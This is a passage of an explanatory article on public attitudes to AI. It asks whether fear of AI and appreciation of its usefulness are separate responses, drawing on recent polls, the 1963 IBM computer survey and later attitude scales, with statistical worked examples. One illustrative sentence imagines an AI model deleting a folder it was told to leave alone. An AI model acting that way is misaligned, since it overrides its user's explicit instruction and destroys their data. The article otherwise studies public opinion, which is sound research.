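# Fear of AI and appreciation of its usefulness: are they separate public responses?

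## What is being asked, and how a survey could answer it

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are what people think and feel about computer systems that do work once thought to need a human mind. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the form of AI many people know best has been the chatbot, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Researchers have studied such attitudes since at least 1963, when they surveyed Americans about computers, and have repeatedly found people who both value and fear the technology.

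*Americans and AI 2026*, a report by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. About 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

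Those could be different people, but sometimes one person holds both views. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had an automated interviewer question 80,508 users of its chatbot, Claude, about their hopes and worries. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an American software engineer: "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match what people want.) This engineer uses a chatbot and thinks AI could end humanity. These views are compatible, since a tool can save an hour today while its successors put everyone in danger. It is still unclear how the two attitudes are connected. The fear could grow out of using AI, shrink with use, or have little to do with it.

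### Five responses to AI

Appreciation of usefulness is the judgement that AI or computers do valuable work, for oneself or for others. A healthcare worker who receives 100 to 150 messages a day told Anthropic that AI had relieved the pressure of documentation. Someone who has never used a chatbot can also judge that software that reads cancer scans is useful. People can find AI useful without being excited by it. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), which sorted free-text answers from eight countries, counted "useful" and "exciting" separately, and South Korea had the largest share of "useful" answers (19%). Respondents there often talked about AI assistants and home automation, which are useful but not very exciting.

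Fear of loss of control is the worry that AI systems will act against human wishes and that people will be unable to stop or correct them. For example, someone whose AI assistant deletes a folder it was told to leave alone might then worry about what a more capable system could do with a power grid.

Fear of social upheaval is worry about what AI will do to jobs, politics and social life while people remain in charge of it. One technical support specialist in Anthropic's interviews lost a job because the company wanted an AI system instead. A manager made that decision, and no machine disobeyed anyone.

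Fear of alien minds is unease at AI seen as a being that thinks or wants things but is unlike a human, whether or not it could do harm. A man whose chatbot says it "enjoyed" their talk may find this creepy without being able to name any harm it could do him. An interview study, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, distinguished "anxiety about non-human intelligence" from fear of losing human work and fear of domination by machines. It linked the anxiety to threats to people's identity, and the other two fears to threats to their safety.

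Existential angst is distress about human purpose, worth or uniqueness. A Colombian once known as an excellent writer in Spanish told Anthropic, "why waste the time?" The term is easily confused with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. People could feel angst about a perfectly safe AI, and they can fear extinction without doubting human purpose. Anthropic counted the two separately. Among its interviewees, 11.7% worried about meaning and creativity, and 6.7% raised existential risk, a category that also included uncontrollable AI.

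A real case can fit more than one heading. When an illustrator loses commissions to an image generator, the lost income belongs under social upheaval, and the feeling that the craft no longer matters belongs under existential angst. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the clients still pay the full fee for drawings nobody needs, and to count any distress that remains as existential angst.

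The word "control" causes more confusion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, combined several worries into one risk score, among them mass unemployment, manipulation of voters and loss of control over people's lives as AI makes more decisions. A warehouse worker whose boss lets an algorithm set the shifts could easily agree with the item on control, but this would be a worry about social upheaval, since the algorithm does exactly what its owner wants. The combined score is good enough for the study's purpose of predicting support for military AI, but it can't show which fear a respondent has. An older scale has the same weakness because, as *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) points out, it adds together fear of robots that make their own decisions and fear of robots that replace workers.

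### Three meanings of "separate"

Two attitudes are statistically separate when a person's score on one poorly predicts their score on the other. They are causally separate when changing one leaves the other unchanged. For example, use and fear would be causally separate if using a chatbot for a month didn't change a new user's fear. Attitudes may also be separate in what triggers them. Saving an afternoon of work might trigger appreciation, and a round of layoffs might trigger fear. Each kind of separateness can exist without the others, as some hypothetical cases show.

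Suppose a thousand people watch a chatbot solve a hard problem, and all of them come away more impressed, to varying degrees. Half of them see a clever tool, and the more impressed they are, the calmer they feel. The other half wonder what next year's version will do, and the more impressed they are, the more afraid they feel. Across the whole group, appreciation and fear are uncorrelated, even though the same event changed both and nearly everyone's appreciation affected their fear.

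In another possible case, trust in companies and governments shapes both attitudes. The more people trust these institutions, the more useful they find AI and the less they fear it. The two scores are then closely linked, and a corporate scandal can lower appreciation and raise fear at the same time. Still, using a good chatbot might convince a distrustful person that AI is useful without changing their fear. In this case, the two attitudes are causally separate, but not separate in either of the other two senses.

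In one hypothetical case, offices bring in AI. Employees appreciate it because it saves them hours, then some months later come to fear it because of dismissals. Both happen to the same employees, so across the country people who score high on appreciation also tend to score high on fear. The employees who know best how well the software does their job are the most frightened by the dismissals, so appreciation deepens the fear even though the dismissals started it.

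A survey with one question on fear of AI and one on its usefulness can test whether the two attitudes are statistically separate. A causal claim needs an experiment, or something close to one, and a claim about events needs measurements before and after them.

### A worked example: 60% and 50%

Imagine a country in which 60% of people find AI useful and 50% fear it. If the two attitudes have nothing to do with each other, half of the people who find AI useful will fear it, just like everyone else. Half of 60% is 30%, so independence predicts that 30% of the population do both. Suppose a survey finds only 20%. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

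| Out of 100 people | Fear AI | Do not fear AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find AI useful | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Do not find AI useful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Only a third of those who find AI useful fear it (20 of 60), against three quarters of the rest (30 of 40). A correlation puts such a pattern into one number between −1 and +1. Zero means that the answers show no tendency to go together or apart, and a negative value means that people who give one answer tend not to give the other. For two yes-or-no questions the usual measure is phi. It takes the share who do both, subtracts the share that independence predicts, and divides by a figure that depends on how common each answer is:

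phi = (0.20 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √(0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50) = −0.10 / 0.245 ≈ −0.41

That is a moderate negative correlation. People in this country who appreciate AI's usefulness are less likely to fear it, although one person in five overall does both.

This matters because reports on AI opinion often stress coexistence. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), covering 32 countries, describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal and often felt by the same people. Coexistence is a much weaker finding than independence, and high percentages alone can guarantee it. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults two separate questions about chatbots. They found 77.3% enthusiastic about the benefits and 69.6% worried about the risks. Those figures add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% of respondents must have been both. Independence would predict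 about 54%. If the true overlap were at its minimum, phi would be about −0.36, not far from the invented country; a larger overlap could bring it to zero or well above. (Their online panel was also more digital than the public at large: 92.7% had used a chatbot, while a 2026 Ipsos study that they cite put the national figure at 58%.)

Correlations can also be positive. Anthropic paired hopes with matching harms, such as emotional support with emotional dependence, and found that interviewees who raised one were more likely to raise the other, with an average correlation of +0.25. In the 60/50 country, that would mean about 36% doing both. The interviewer asked about hopes first and then about what might work against them, which may have encouraged people to mention matching pairs. Anthropic replies that, if so, the correlation should have been about the same for every pair, but it varied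 a good deal.

Most questionnaires have more than two questions, so researchers look for factors, which are groups of answers that rise and fall together. They take each factor as a sign of one underlying attitude. Suppose a hundred people answer three questions about usefulness (does AI save time, help doctors, give good answers?) and three about fear. If people who say yes to one usefulness question tend to say yes to the other two, those answers form a factor. The fear answers may form a factor of their own. But if the usefulness and fear answers are almost perfect opposites, a single factor is enough, with "useful" at one end and "frightening" at the other. A correlation like −0.41 falls in between. There may be two factors, but people who score high on one tend to score low on the other, so finding two factors does not prove that the attitudes are independent.

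In some surveys, positive and negative attitudes are nearly unrelated. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021) cites a questionnaire on humanoid robots whose positive and negative parts correlated at only .21 overall and .01 among Japanese respondents.

### Why one question cannot settle it

In the best-known American question on the subject, the Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". In June 2026, the shares choosing each answer were 9%, 52% and 37%. The question works well for tracking which feeling is stronger, but it puts both on a single scale and so records only the difference between them.

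Suppose a survey asks four people whether they are more excited or more concerned about AI, and we could score each feeling from 0 to 10. Ana scores 9 on both and Ben scores 1 on both, so they both answer "equally". Carla has 7 for excitement and 9 for concern, and David has 0 and 2, so they both answer "more concerned", although Carla may well use a chatbot every day and David hardly cares. If Ben's excitement then drops to 0, he also answers "more concerned" without being any more worried than before. However many people respond, their answers can't show whether excited people are more or less concerned than others. The survey also measures excitement, which is not the same as finding AI useful.

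A score in the middle of a scale can hide a strong conflict, as Stapels and Eyssel showed by comparing robots with staplers. In their pilot study, 39 people rated words from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), and "robot" scored 4.03 and "stapler" 4.10. In the main experiment, 45 people again rated the two about the same on a single scale, but they reported far more mixed feelings and more arousal about robots than about staplers. Both groups were small and mostly students, so the results are a poor guide to how the public feels about robots.

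Asking about usefulness and fear in two separate questions is safer than using a single scale, because if the attitudes are opposites, the answers will have a strong negative correlation. Some psychologists would object that good and bad feelings are opposites, so a single scale would lose nothing. A team that included McGraw and Cacioppo found some support for this view. Most people in typical situations felt either happy or sad, though many felt both after graduating, moving out of a dormitory or watching the film *Life Is Beautiful*. But usefulness and fear are a different sort of pair, because the opposite of useful is useless, and a chainsaw is both useful and frightening.

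### Selection, and the trouble with "familiarity"

Asking about fear and usefulness in separate questions does not show what causes either response. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that 54% of those who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. This difference alone does not show that using AI reduces worry.

But users can be less afraid of AI than non-users even if using it has no effect on anyone's fear. Suppose fifty of a hundred people fear AI, and a chatbot is taken up by 35 of the fifty who are unafraid but only 15 of the fifty who are afraid. A survey will then find fear among 30% of users (15 of 50) and 70% of non-users (35 of 50), a 40-point gap that use did not cause. In real surveys too, people who choose to use AI may have feared it less from the start, which is called selection. Anthropic's own data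 give reason to suspect this. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users, who use AI daily both at work and in private life, describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects that outlook.

People may avoid chatbots for reasons other than fear. According to the technology news site The Next Web (2026), 60% of the Americans who told Pew they do not use chatbots cited lack of interest. These people may see no use for chatbots. But if people who appreciate AI less also tend to fear it more, non-users will still be more fearful than users. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who receives a chatbot, so that both groups contain roughly similar proportions of fearful and fearless people.

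Researchers also use "familiarity" with AI to mean different things: having heard of it, using it or knowing how it works. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, report that 96% of US adults have heard or read at least a little about AI and 48% a lot, while 87% have heard of chatbots. About half use chatbots, and 18% are very or extremely confident in their ability to use them. None of these figures measures knowledge of how AI works, which would require a test with right and wrong answers. Even use is hard to measure by asking people, since 10% of adults are not sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results. People also have different things in mind when they answer. When asked which technology they first think of as AI, about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

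## The 1963 IBM survey of attitudes to computers, and its repeats

When IBM surveyed Americans about computers in 1963, few had ever seen one. Most knew about them from newspapers and television, and newspapers had been calling computers "brains" since 1946.

In February 1946 the Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator built for the US Army. At the press conference ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to reach its target. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Headline writers called the machine an electronic brain, a magic brain, a wizard and a mathematical Frankenstein. The London *Times* printed a letter from the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested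 ENIAC himself, protesting at its headline "An Electronic Brain", but the British press went on using the phrase.

Martin argues that such headlines shaped public ideas about computers for decades. That is plausible, though headlines don't show what readers thought. Cartoons have the same limit. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood found boxes of them in IBM's archives, along with articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee to stop thinking, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. The employee might fear for his job, or he might be hurt that a machine now does the thinking. Survey researchers can at least ask about these two feelings separately.

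### Lee's two currents

Robert S. Lee, a social psychologist at IBM, ran a survey of attitudes to computers in May 1963. His team first did exploratory research to learn the range of opinions, and interviewers then questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans in person. Lee described the results in the computer magazine Datamation in December 1966. His academic paper on the survey came out in 1970, so later writers often date the answers to that year, seven years too late.

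Respondents used a Likert scale to mark how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements about computers. *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) reprints 17 of the statements. Some describe computers as useful tools that speed up scientific progress, free people for more interesting work and matter to the space programme. Others, such as "They can think like a human being thinks," present computers as something stranger.

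Lee found two dimensions in the answers. The mainstream view, which he called the "beneficial tool of man" perspective, was that computers helped business and science and would help even more in future. In the other, the "awesome thinking machine" perspective, the computer is an independent superbrain that solves problems ordinary people can't begin to understand. Many people who were excited about the benefits were also uneasy about the superbrain. Lee thought the two feelings were also statistically separate, and described them as "two completely independent currents of thought and emotion".

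According to Lee, the unease came more from the idea that a machine could think than from worries about jobs. People had assumed that only humans could think, so they felt demoted and inferior to the machine. Lee compared this with the blows to human pride from Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, who had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, placed humans among the animals and denied that people fully control their own minds. The reaction he describes is close to existential angst, mixed with a fear of alien minds, and has little to do with the fear of losing control of a machine that does damage.

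Appreciation was highest among people who knew the business world, liked mechanical things, were optimistic or were open to new ideas. Young people with a college education were the most eager to learn how computers worked. The unease had a different pattern. Among educated people, it was highest in those who had the least contact with computers and almost absent in those who worked with them directly.

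Psychologists later used Lee's statements to study personality. Agnir describes two experiments in which Coovert and Goldstein gave the statements to undergraduates along with a test of "locus of control", how far people believe they control what happens to them. Students who felt more in control had more positive attitudes to computers. But this result is based on a single score for attitude, so it doesn't show whether these students appreciated computers more, felt less uneasy about them, or both.

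Lee's word "completely" is probably too strong. His magazine article is qualitative and doesn't report the correlation between the two currents. His findings also suggest some connection. People who knew the business world were the most appreciative, and people whose work brought them near computers were less uneasy than others with a similar education. These groups must have overlapped, so unless something else offset the overlap, the more appreciative people would have been at least slightly less uneasy.

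### Did contact with computers remove the unease?

Lee thought that familiarity reduced unease, and he supported this with a fairly careful comparison. He looked at college-educated people who had no technical training and did not use computers. Those who had indirect exposure to computers, through their work or through acquaintances who used them, were less likely to feel uneasy than the rest. He also cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied about 60 users of an early shared computer system at MIT and found hardly any anxiety about the machine.

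Comparing people of similar education rules out education as the explanation, but selection remains a problem. Someone who found computers creepy in 1963 could easily have avoided a job near them, and an MIT researcher who signed up to use one was probably not frightened beforehand.

Direct users had different worries. *The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) reported on a survey of scientists' experience with computers, in which some users feared that thinking would suffer, and with it the aesthetic appeal of science. Yet the heaviest users were the most convinced that they would use computers more in future. Scientists with this fear know that the machine is no superbrain, but they worry about what will happen to their own minds. Lee could have missed this fear if he was looking for people in awe of the machine.

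Lee doubted that his finding would hold once computers spread to the general public. He was particularly unsure how people without technical training would react to programs that could both adapt and hold a conversation. In 1963 the people in close contact with computers mostly used them for calculations and processing business records, so their calm is weak evidence about how people feel after talking to a chatbot.

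### Fear, awe or a belief about machines

The "thinking machine" dimension is easy to mistake for a measure of fear. Lee's questionnaire contained several kinds of statement besides those about usefulness:

| What agreement expresses | Statement |
|---|---|
| A belief about what machines can do | "There is no limit to what these machines can do" |
| Awe | "They are so amazing that they stagger your imagination" |
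| Unease | "Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening" |
| Fear of loss of control | "Someday in the future, these machines may be running our lives for us" |
| Fear of social upheaval | "These machines help to create unemployment" |
| Existential angst | "With these machines, the individual person will not count for much anymore" |

A person can believe in thinking machines without being uneasy about computers, or be uneasy without that belief. An engineer in 1963 might have believed that machines would soon think like people and been delighted. A bookkeeper might have known that the computer only added up columns and still found it frightening, because that was the bookkeeper's job. If most people had been like these two, belief in thinking machines would not have gone together with unease.

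Lee thought that believing the computer worked independently of human will put people in awe of it, and that the awe made them uneasy. A survey taken at one moment can't test that order, and people who already felt uneasy about computers may have been readier to believe the stories about electronic brains. It is safer to read the dimension as a belief about machines together with the feelings that accompanied it in 1963, so a high score doesn't show that a person was frightened. Psychologists now call crediting a machine with a mind "mind perception" and measure it separately from fear.

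### What IBM stood to gain

IBM and the rest of the computer industry had a commercial interest in the survey's findings. According to Yood, the industry had run a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the image of the electronic brain as a destroyer of jobs. Lee's conclusion that jobs were not central to the unease therefore suited the industry. So did his view that the unease rested on a misunderstanding, since explaining how computers work costs less than protecting people from layoffs.

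The choice of statements could have made Lee's results suit his employer, though there is no sign that he shaped them to do so. Three of the 17 reprinted statements compare machines with human minds: machines can be smarter than people, they think as humans do, and they make important decisions better. Only one mentions unemployment. A single statement can't form a factor, so the analysis would have had trouble finding a separate fear about jobs, even a strong one. Lee wrote that close analysis of the data supported his conclusion about jobs, but his magazine article doesn't describe that analysis.

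On the other hand, if IBM had only wanted reassurance, it would hardly have welcomed the news that its product made people feel inferior. Lee also admitted that the industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged the misconceptions. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, also saw the early computer as a thinking machine, so the public had not invented the idea out of ignorance.

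### From thinking machines to dehumanising ones

Later researchers mostly studied smaller, more specific groups. They continued to find both appreciation of computers and hostility to them, but the hostility was increasingly about bureaucracy, jobs and privacy.

In 1975 the magazine *Creative Computing* collected answers from 843 people (300 adults and 543 young people) in the United States and Germany. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* reported that about a third of them had training or experience in using computers. Most people in both groups thought that computers would improve education (87% of adults and 84% of young people), while 37% of adults and 40% of young people agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number.

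At least 24% of the adults must have agreed with both statements. If agreeing with one were unrelated to agreeing with the other, about 32% would have agreed with both. *Creative Computing* published only the totals for each statement, which are consistent with either figure.

The 1975 survey can't confirm or refute Lee's second dimension, because none of the 17 statements in Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) was about whether computers could think. The closest was that computers are "a tool just like a hammer or lathe", and 73% of adults and 61% of young people agreed. Someone who agrees with that is unlikely to be in awe of a superbrain. But they could still fear that computers will put people out of work, so we can infer little about other fears from their answer.

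*Creative Computing* also compared its adult respondents with those in a 1971 survey by *Time* magazine and a federation of computing societies. The share who thought that computers dehumanise society fell from 54% to 37%, which *Creative Computing* called a positive shift in attitude. But the 1971 survey used a national sample, and readers of a computing magazine are likely to be fonder of computers than the general public, so the drop may only reflect who answered.

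In 1982 Zoltan and Chapanis gave a 64-item questionnaire to accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore. The largest factor in the answers closely resembled Lee's "beneficial tool". The next was a negative view of computers as cold, impersonal, unforgiving and dehumanising. These are not complaints that computers have minds, and may even be complaints that they lack them.

Morrison's Australian study is the closest to a true repeat, because he gave Lee's questionnaire to students at the University of New England in New South Wales. In *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983), he reported much concern that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. The first factor in his analysis was negative, covering jobs, dehumanisation and doubts about whether computers were reliable. It came ahead of the "beneficial tool" factor, which had been first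 in Lee's analysis. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed over the previous decade.

They may have, but the order of the factors is poor evidence for it. The first factor accounts for most of the differences between people's answers, but it isn't necessarily the most common attitude. Suppose 95 of 100 students agree with every statement about usefulness, while the statements about dehumanisation split them 50 to 50. Almost all the disagreement is then about dehumanisation, so the negative factor comes first, even though nearly every student appreciates computers. Morrison was also comparing Australian students with the whole American public, and the interval was about 20 years rather than ten, since Lee's interviews dated from 1963.

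Still, Morrison's result is useful because he asked Lee's questions. Zoltan and Chapanis may have found a negative factor without thinking machines in it because of the questions they chose. Morrison's students were asked whether they agreed that computers think like people, but they were mainly divided over jobs, dehumanisation and power.

Two American studies from the same years support the idea that liking and disliking computers are not simply opposites. Mathews and Wolf, whose work Agnir summarises, wrote 20 "appreciative" statements and 20 "critical" ones and gave them to 410 undergraduates. Women scored higher than men on appreciation but were equally critical. If appreciation and criticism were opposite ends of a single scale, the women would also have been less critical than the men.

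The other study was a telephone poll of 1,076 Texans in 1984. Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987), in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, looked for one underlying scale from optimism to pessimism and didn't find a strong one. People who thought that only a few could afford the new technologies also tended to think that only a few would benefit (a correlation of .54). No other pair of answers correlated above .20. For example, whether people thought that the government would use the technology to invade their privacy did little to predict whether they expected it to give them more control over what they watched and read. However, the poll was about technologies such as interactive cable television, which few people would compare to a brain.

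### A library catalogue that people accepted

All these studies asked about computers in general. A study at Morrison's university also asked people about a computer system they had just used. The library introduced a computerised catalogue in March 1984, and in April visitors could answer a questionnaire on the same terminals. Noble and O'Connor, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), discarded about a third of the response sets because people had skipped questions or given the same answer every time, which left 271 valid sets.

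Of the 48 questions, 15 were about computers in general. Noble and O'Connor drew these from Lee's survey and from research by Marvin and Winther. One read "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter." Noble and O'Connor told their statistics program to find two factors. One, distrust, was made up of statements that computers refuse to trust their users, act as if they always know best and make serious mistakes by ignoring the human factor. The other, positive acceptance, was made up of statements that computers are exciting, free people for more imaginative work and will bring a better life to the average person.

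The distrust factor explained 17.9% of the variance in people's answers (2.678 of 15 units, one for each statement), and the acceptance factor explained 13.9%. Together they explained slightly less than a third, so most of the differences between people's answers were due to something other than general distrust or general acceptance.

Almost all respondents (95.6%) accepted the catalogue. Noble and O'Connor found it ironic that these same people varied so widely in their distrust of computers, and thought that librarians should be concerned. The contrast is real but weaker than it sounds, because they judged the spread by factor scores. Statistics programs normally centre these on zero, so some people will always come out as high in distrust, even in a group that trusts computers. The average answers to the separate statements are more informative. Lower numbers meant agreement, on what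 appears to be a seven-point scale. The statement that computers have their own minds averaged 5.7, and the statement that the individual will no longer count for much averaged 5.5. Most people disagreed with both. They were readier to agree with a statement about people misusing computers, that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands (3.1).

The respondents were also people who had chosen to use a catalogue terminal and then to answer a long questionnaire on it. Anyone who hated the new catalogue could have used the old one. And someone can accept one catalogue while distrusting computers in general. A comparison of the two general factors, distrust and acceptance, is better evidence of how fear and appreciation are related.

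Here the method largely decided the answer in advance. Noble and O'Connor used a technique called varimax, which produces factors that are uncorrelated with each other whatever people answer. Any real connection between distrust and acceptance has to appear elsewhere, in statements that belong partly to both factors. Each statement has a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and +1 that gives its correlation with that factor. Multiplying two statements' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives a rough estimate of how the two statements correlate. For "the individual person will not count for very much anymore" and "a better way of life for the average person", this gives:

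0.607 × (−0.320) + (−0.335) × 0.626 ≈ −0.40

So people who thought that the individual would stop counting tended to doubt that computers would improve ordinary lives. The same calculation for "computers have their own minds" and "there's something exciting and fascinating about electronic brain machines" gives only about 0.07, which means that finding computers exciting was almost unrelated to thinking that they had minds of their own. These estimates are crude, because the two factors leave out so much of the variation, but they suggest that how separate appreciation and fear look depends heavily on which benefit and which fear a researcher asks about.

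Lee's "thinking machine" statements, which express belief in the computer's powers or wonder at them, went with enthusiasm as well as distrust, at least among these library users. "There is no limit to what these computers can do" loaded 0.32 on distrust and 0.48 on acceptance. The statement that computers make important decisions better than people loaded almost equally on the two, and the one about computers staggering the imagination loaded clearly more on acceptance. If believing in very powerful computers were simply a form of fear, these statements would be expected to load on distrust alone.

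Distrust was somewhat related to use. Noble and O'Connor compared a distrustful third of their respondents with a more trusting third. The distrustful group was less likely to plan on using the catalogue in future, expected to use it on fewer of their visits, and found its commands harder to remember. The difference in planned future use was statistically significant (p = 0.0001) but small. On a scale where 1 meant most likely to use it, the distrustful group averaged 1.33 and the trusting group 1.03, so even the distrustful mostly intended to use it again.

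That finding needs some caution because the paper is inconsistent about the direction of its scores. The text describes the distrustful group as older, but in the printed averages it is the younger group. When comparing people high and low in acceptance, the text takes some of the enthusiasts' traits from one group's column and some from the other's. If the connection between distrust and use is as reported, the two were not fully separate even in this library. That connection still wouldn't show that distrust discouraged use, since people may have come to distrust computers because they struggled with the commands.

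Appreciation doesn't guarantee use either. Agnir describes a study in which B. Offir interviewed physiology teachers at the University of London, who were very positive about computers in teaching. Offir then had programs written to suit their courses and left the teachers free to use them, but none did.

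## Questionnaires that score fear and acceptance of AI separately

Noble and O'Connor used a statistical method that required distrust and acceptance of computers to be uncorrelated. Several AI questionnaires from the 2020s also give each person a positive and a negative score, but psychologists now allow the two scores to correlate, so the correlation between them reflects how people answered.

One of the two widely used questionnaires of this kind is the GAAIS, which Schepman and Rodway (2020) introduced in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They wrote 32 statements about AI's benefits, people's emotional reactions and their concerns, and put them to 100 people. The answers formed a positive and a negative factor. Schepman and Rodway then cut the list to 20 by dropping statements that fitted both factors or neither. This is normal practice,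 but it can make two attitudes look more distinct than they are. In the library study, some statements about the computer's powers were linked to both distrust and acceptance, and Schepman and Rodway would probably have dropped statements like those.

Twelve of the 20 statements are positive. Five describe benefits, such as economic opportunities or better wellbeing, and two describe feelings (AI is exciting, and what it can do is impressive). Three express a wish to use AI in daily life, at work, and in place of a human for routine transactions. The other two are that AI can perform better than humans and that it would be better than an employee in many routine jobs. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI might well agree with those two, which would raise their positive score.

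The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has five statements, which people rate from 0 to 10. In *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Sindermann, Sha and colleagues based the statements on a German media debate about whether AI would destroy jobs or harm humankind. Two statements measure acceptance ("I trust artificial intelligence" and one about AI benefiting humankind), and the other three measure fear. The main samples were 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK, most of them students in their early twenties. The answers formed an acceptance factor and a fear factor in all three countries, though the two-factor model fitted the Chinese answers poorly.

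### What goes into a fear score

The table lists the negative statements from both questionnaires, slightly shortened. The GAAIS loadings on the fear factor come from 304 British adults, and the ATAI loadings come from the German sample.

| Statement | Questionnaire | Loading | Closest kind of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is sinister | GAAIS | 0.85 | Unspecified, perhaps alien minds |
| Future uses of AI make me shiver | GAAIS | 0.81 | Unspecified |
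| AI is dangerous | GAAIS | 0.71 | Unspecified |
| AI might take control of people | GAAIS | 0.59 | Loss of control |
| People like me will suffer if AI spreads | GAAIS | 0.57 | Probably social upheaval |
| AI is used to spy on people | GAAIS | 0.48 | Social upheaval |
| Organisations use AI unethically | GAAIS | 0.41 | Social upheaval |
| AI systems make many errors | GAAIS | 0.31 | None (a doubt about usefulness) |
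| I fear AI | ATAI | 0.83 | Unspecified |
| AI will destroy humankind | ATAI | 0.64 | Existential risk |
| AI will cause many job losses | ATAI | 0.42 | Social upheaval |

Most of the statements with the highest loadings don't mention a specific harm, so both scores largely measure a general dread of AI. Neither questionnaire has a statement about existential angst.

Adding different fears together can also give very different people the same score. Suppose Eva gives 10 to job losses and 1 to each of the other two ATAI statements, while Farid gives 4 to all three. Both average 4, but Eva is sure that AI will put people out of work and is hardly afraid of AI itself, while Farid is moderately worried about everything the statements cover, including the end of humankind.

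The statement about job losses is only weakly related to the ATAI fear factor. The factor accounts for about 18% of the variation in answers to the statement in Germany (the loading squared, 0.42²), 8% in the UK and 5% in China. Sindermann and colleagues suspected that this was because students, including many at a technical university in China, saw little threat to their own careers. They expected the statement to fit the factor better among working people.

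*The darker side of positive AI attitudes* (2025) provides a hint that it now does. About 1,050 people answered the same statements, and the three fear statements had a reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.66 among the German students. Reliability is how consistently people answer the statements in a scale, from 0 to 1. But the later study used a five-point answer scale, and higher reliability could also come from a closer link between the other two statements.

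### Distinguishable but not independent

In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) tested their 20 statements on those 304 British adults and then on another 300, all in 2021. In both samples, a two-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model.

They reported correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 between the two scores. The positive sign is misleading because they reverse-score the negative statements, so a high "negative" score means little fear. If a high score meant a lot of fear, the correlations would be −0.40 and −0.48. Other researchers have also been confused by this scoring. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (2026) describes it both ways in one paragraph.

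Squaring a correlation gives the variance that two scores share:

r² = (−0.48)² ≈ 0.23

The fear and positive scores share 23% of their variation, so the two attitudes are distinguishable but not independent. If both scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people with above-average positive scores will also have above-average fear. That share would be half if the attitudes were unrelated and zero if they were exact opposites.

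The underlying attitudes are probably more closely related than the scores, since random error in people's answers weakens any correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together, here 0.85 and 0.82:

−0.48 / √(0.85 × 0.82) ≈ −0.57

That matches the estimate from Schepman and Rodway's two-factor model and raises the shared variance to about a third. For the ATAI, Sindermann and colleagues found a negative relation between acceptance and fear in Germany, China and the UK, and again in a second Chinese sample of 82. Back-calculating from their factor results gives a corrected German correlation of very roughly −0.5.

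An American study found a weaker link. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 people about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Fear of it correlated at −0.30 with a favourable attitude to AI, so the two shared 9% of their variance. This may slightly overstate the link between fear and appreciation, because one of the four attitude questions asked whether AI was dangerous or safe.

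Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, but the two-factor pattern has appeared again since. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) found it with ten statements and a representative sample of 500 British people surveyed in 2024. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2025) kept both factors after dropping four statements. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* found separate acceptance and fear factors among 576 Chinese people who already used chatbots or similar systems.

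None of this supports Lee's "completely independent currents", at least for AI.

### Could the wording create the second factor?

The GAAIS puts all its favourable statements about AI on the positive subscale and all its unfavourable ones on the negative subscale. The negative statements might therefore form a separate factor because of their wording, even if people have only one attitude to AI.

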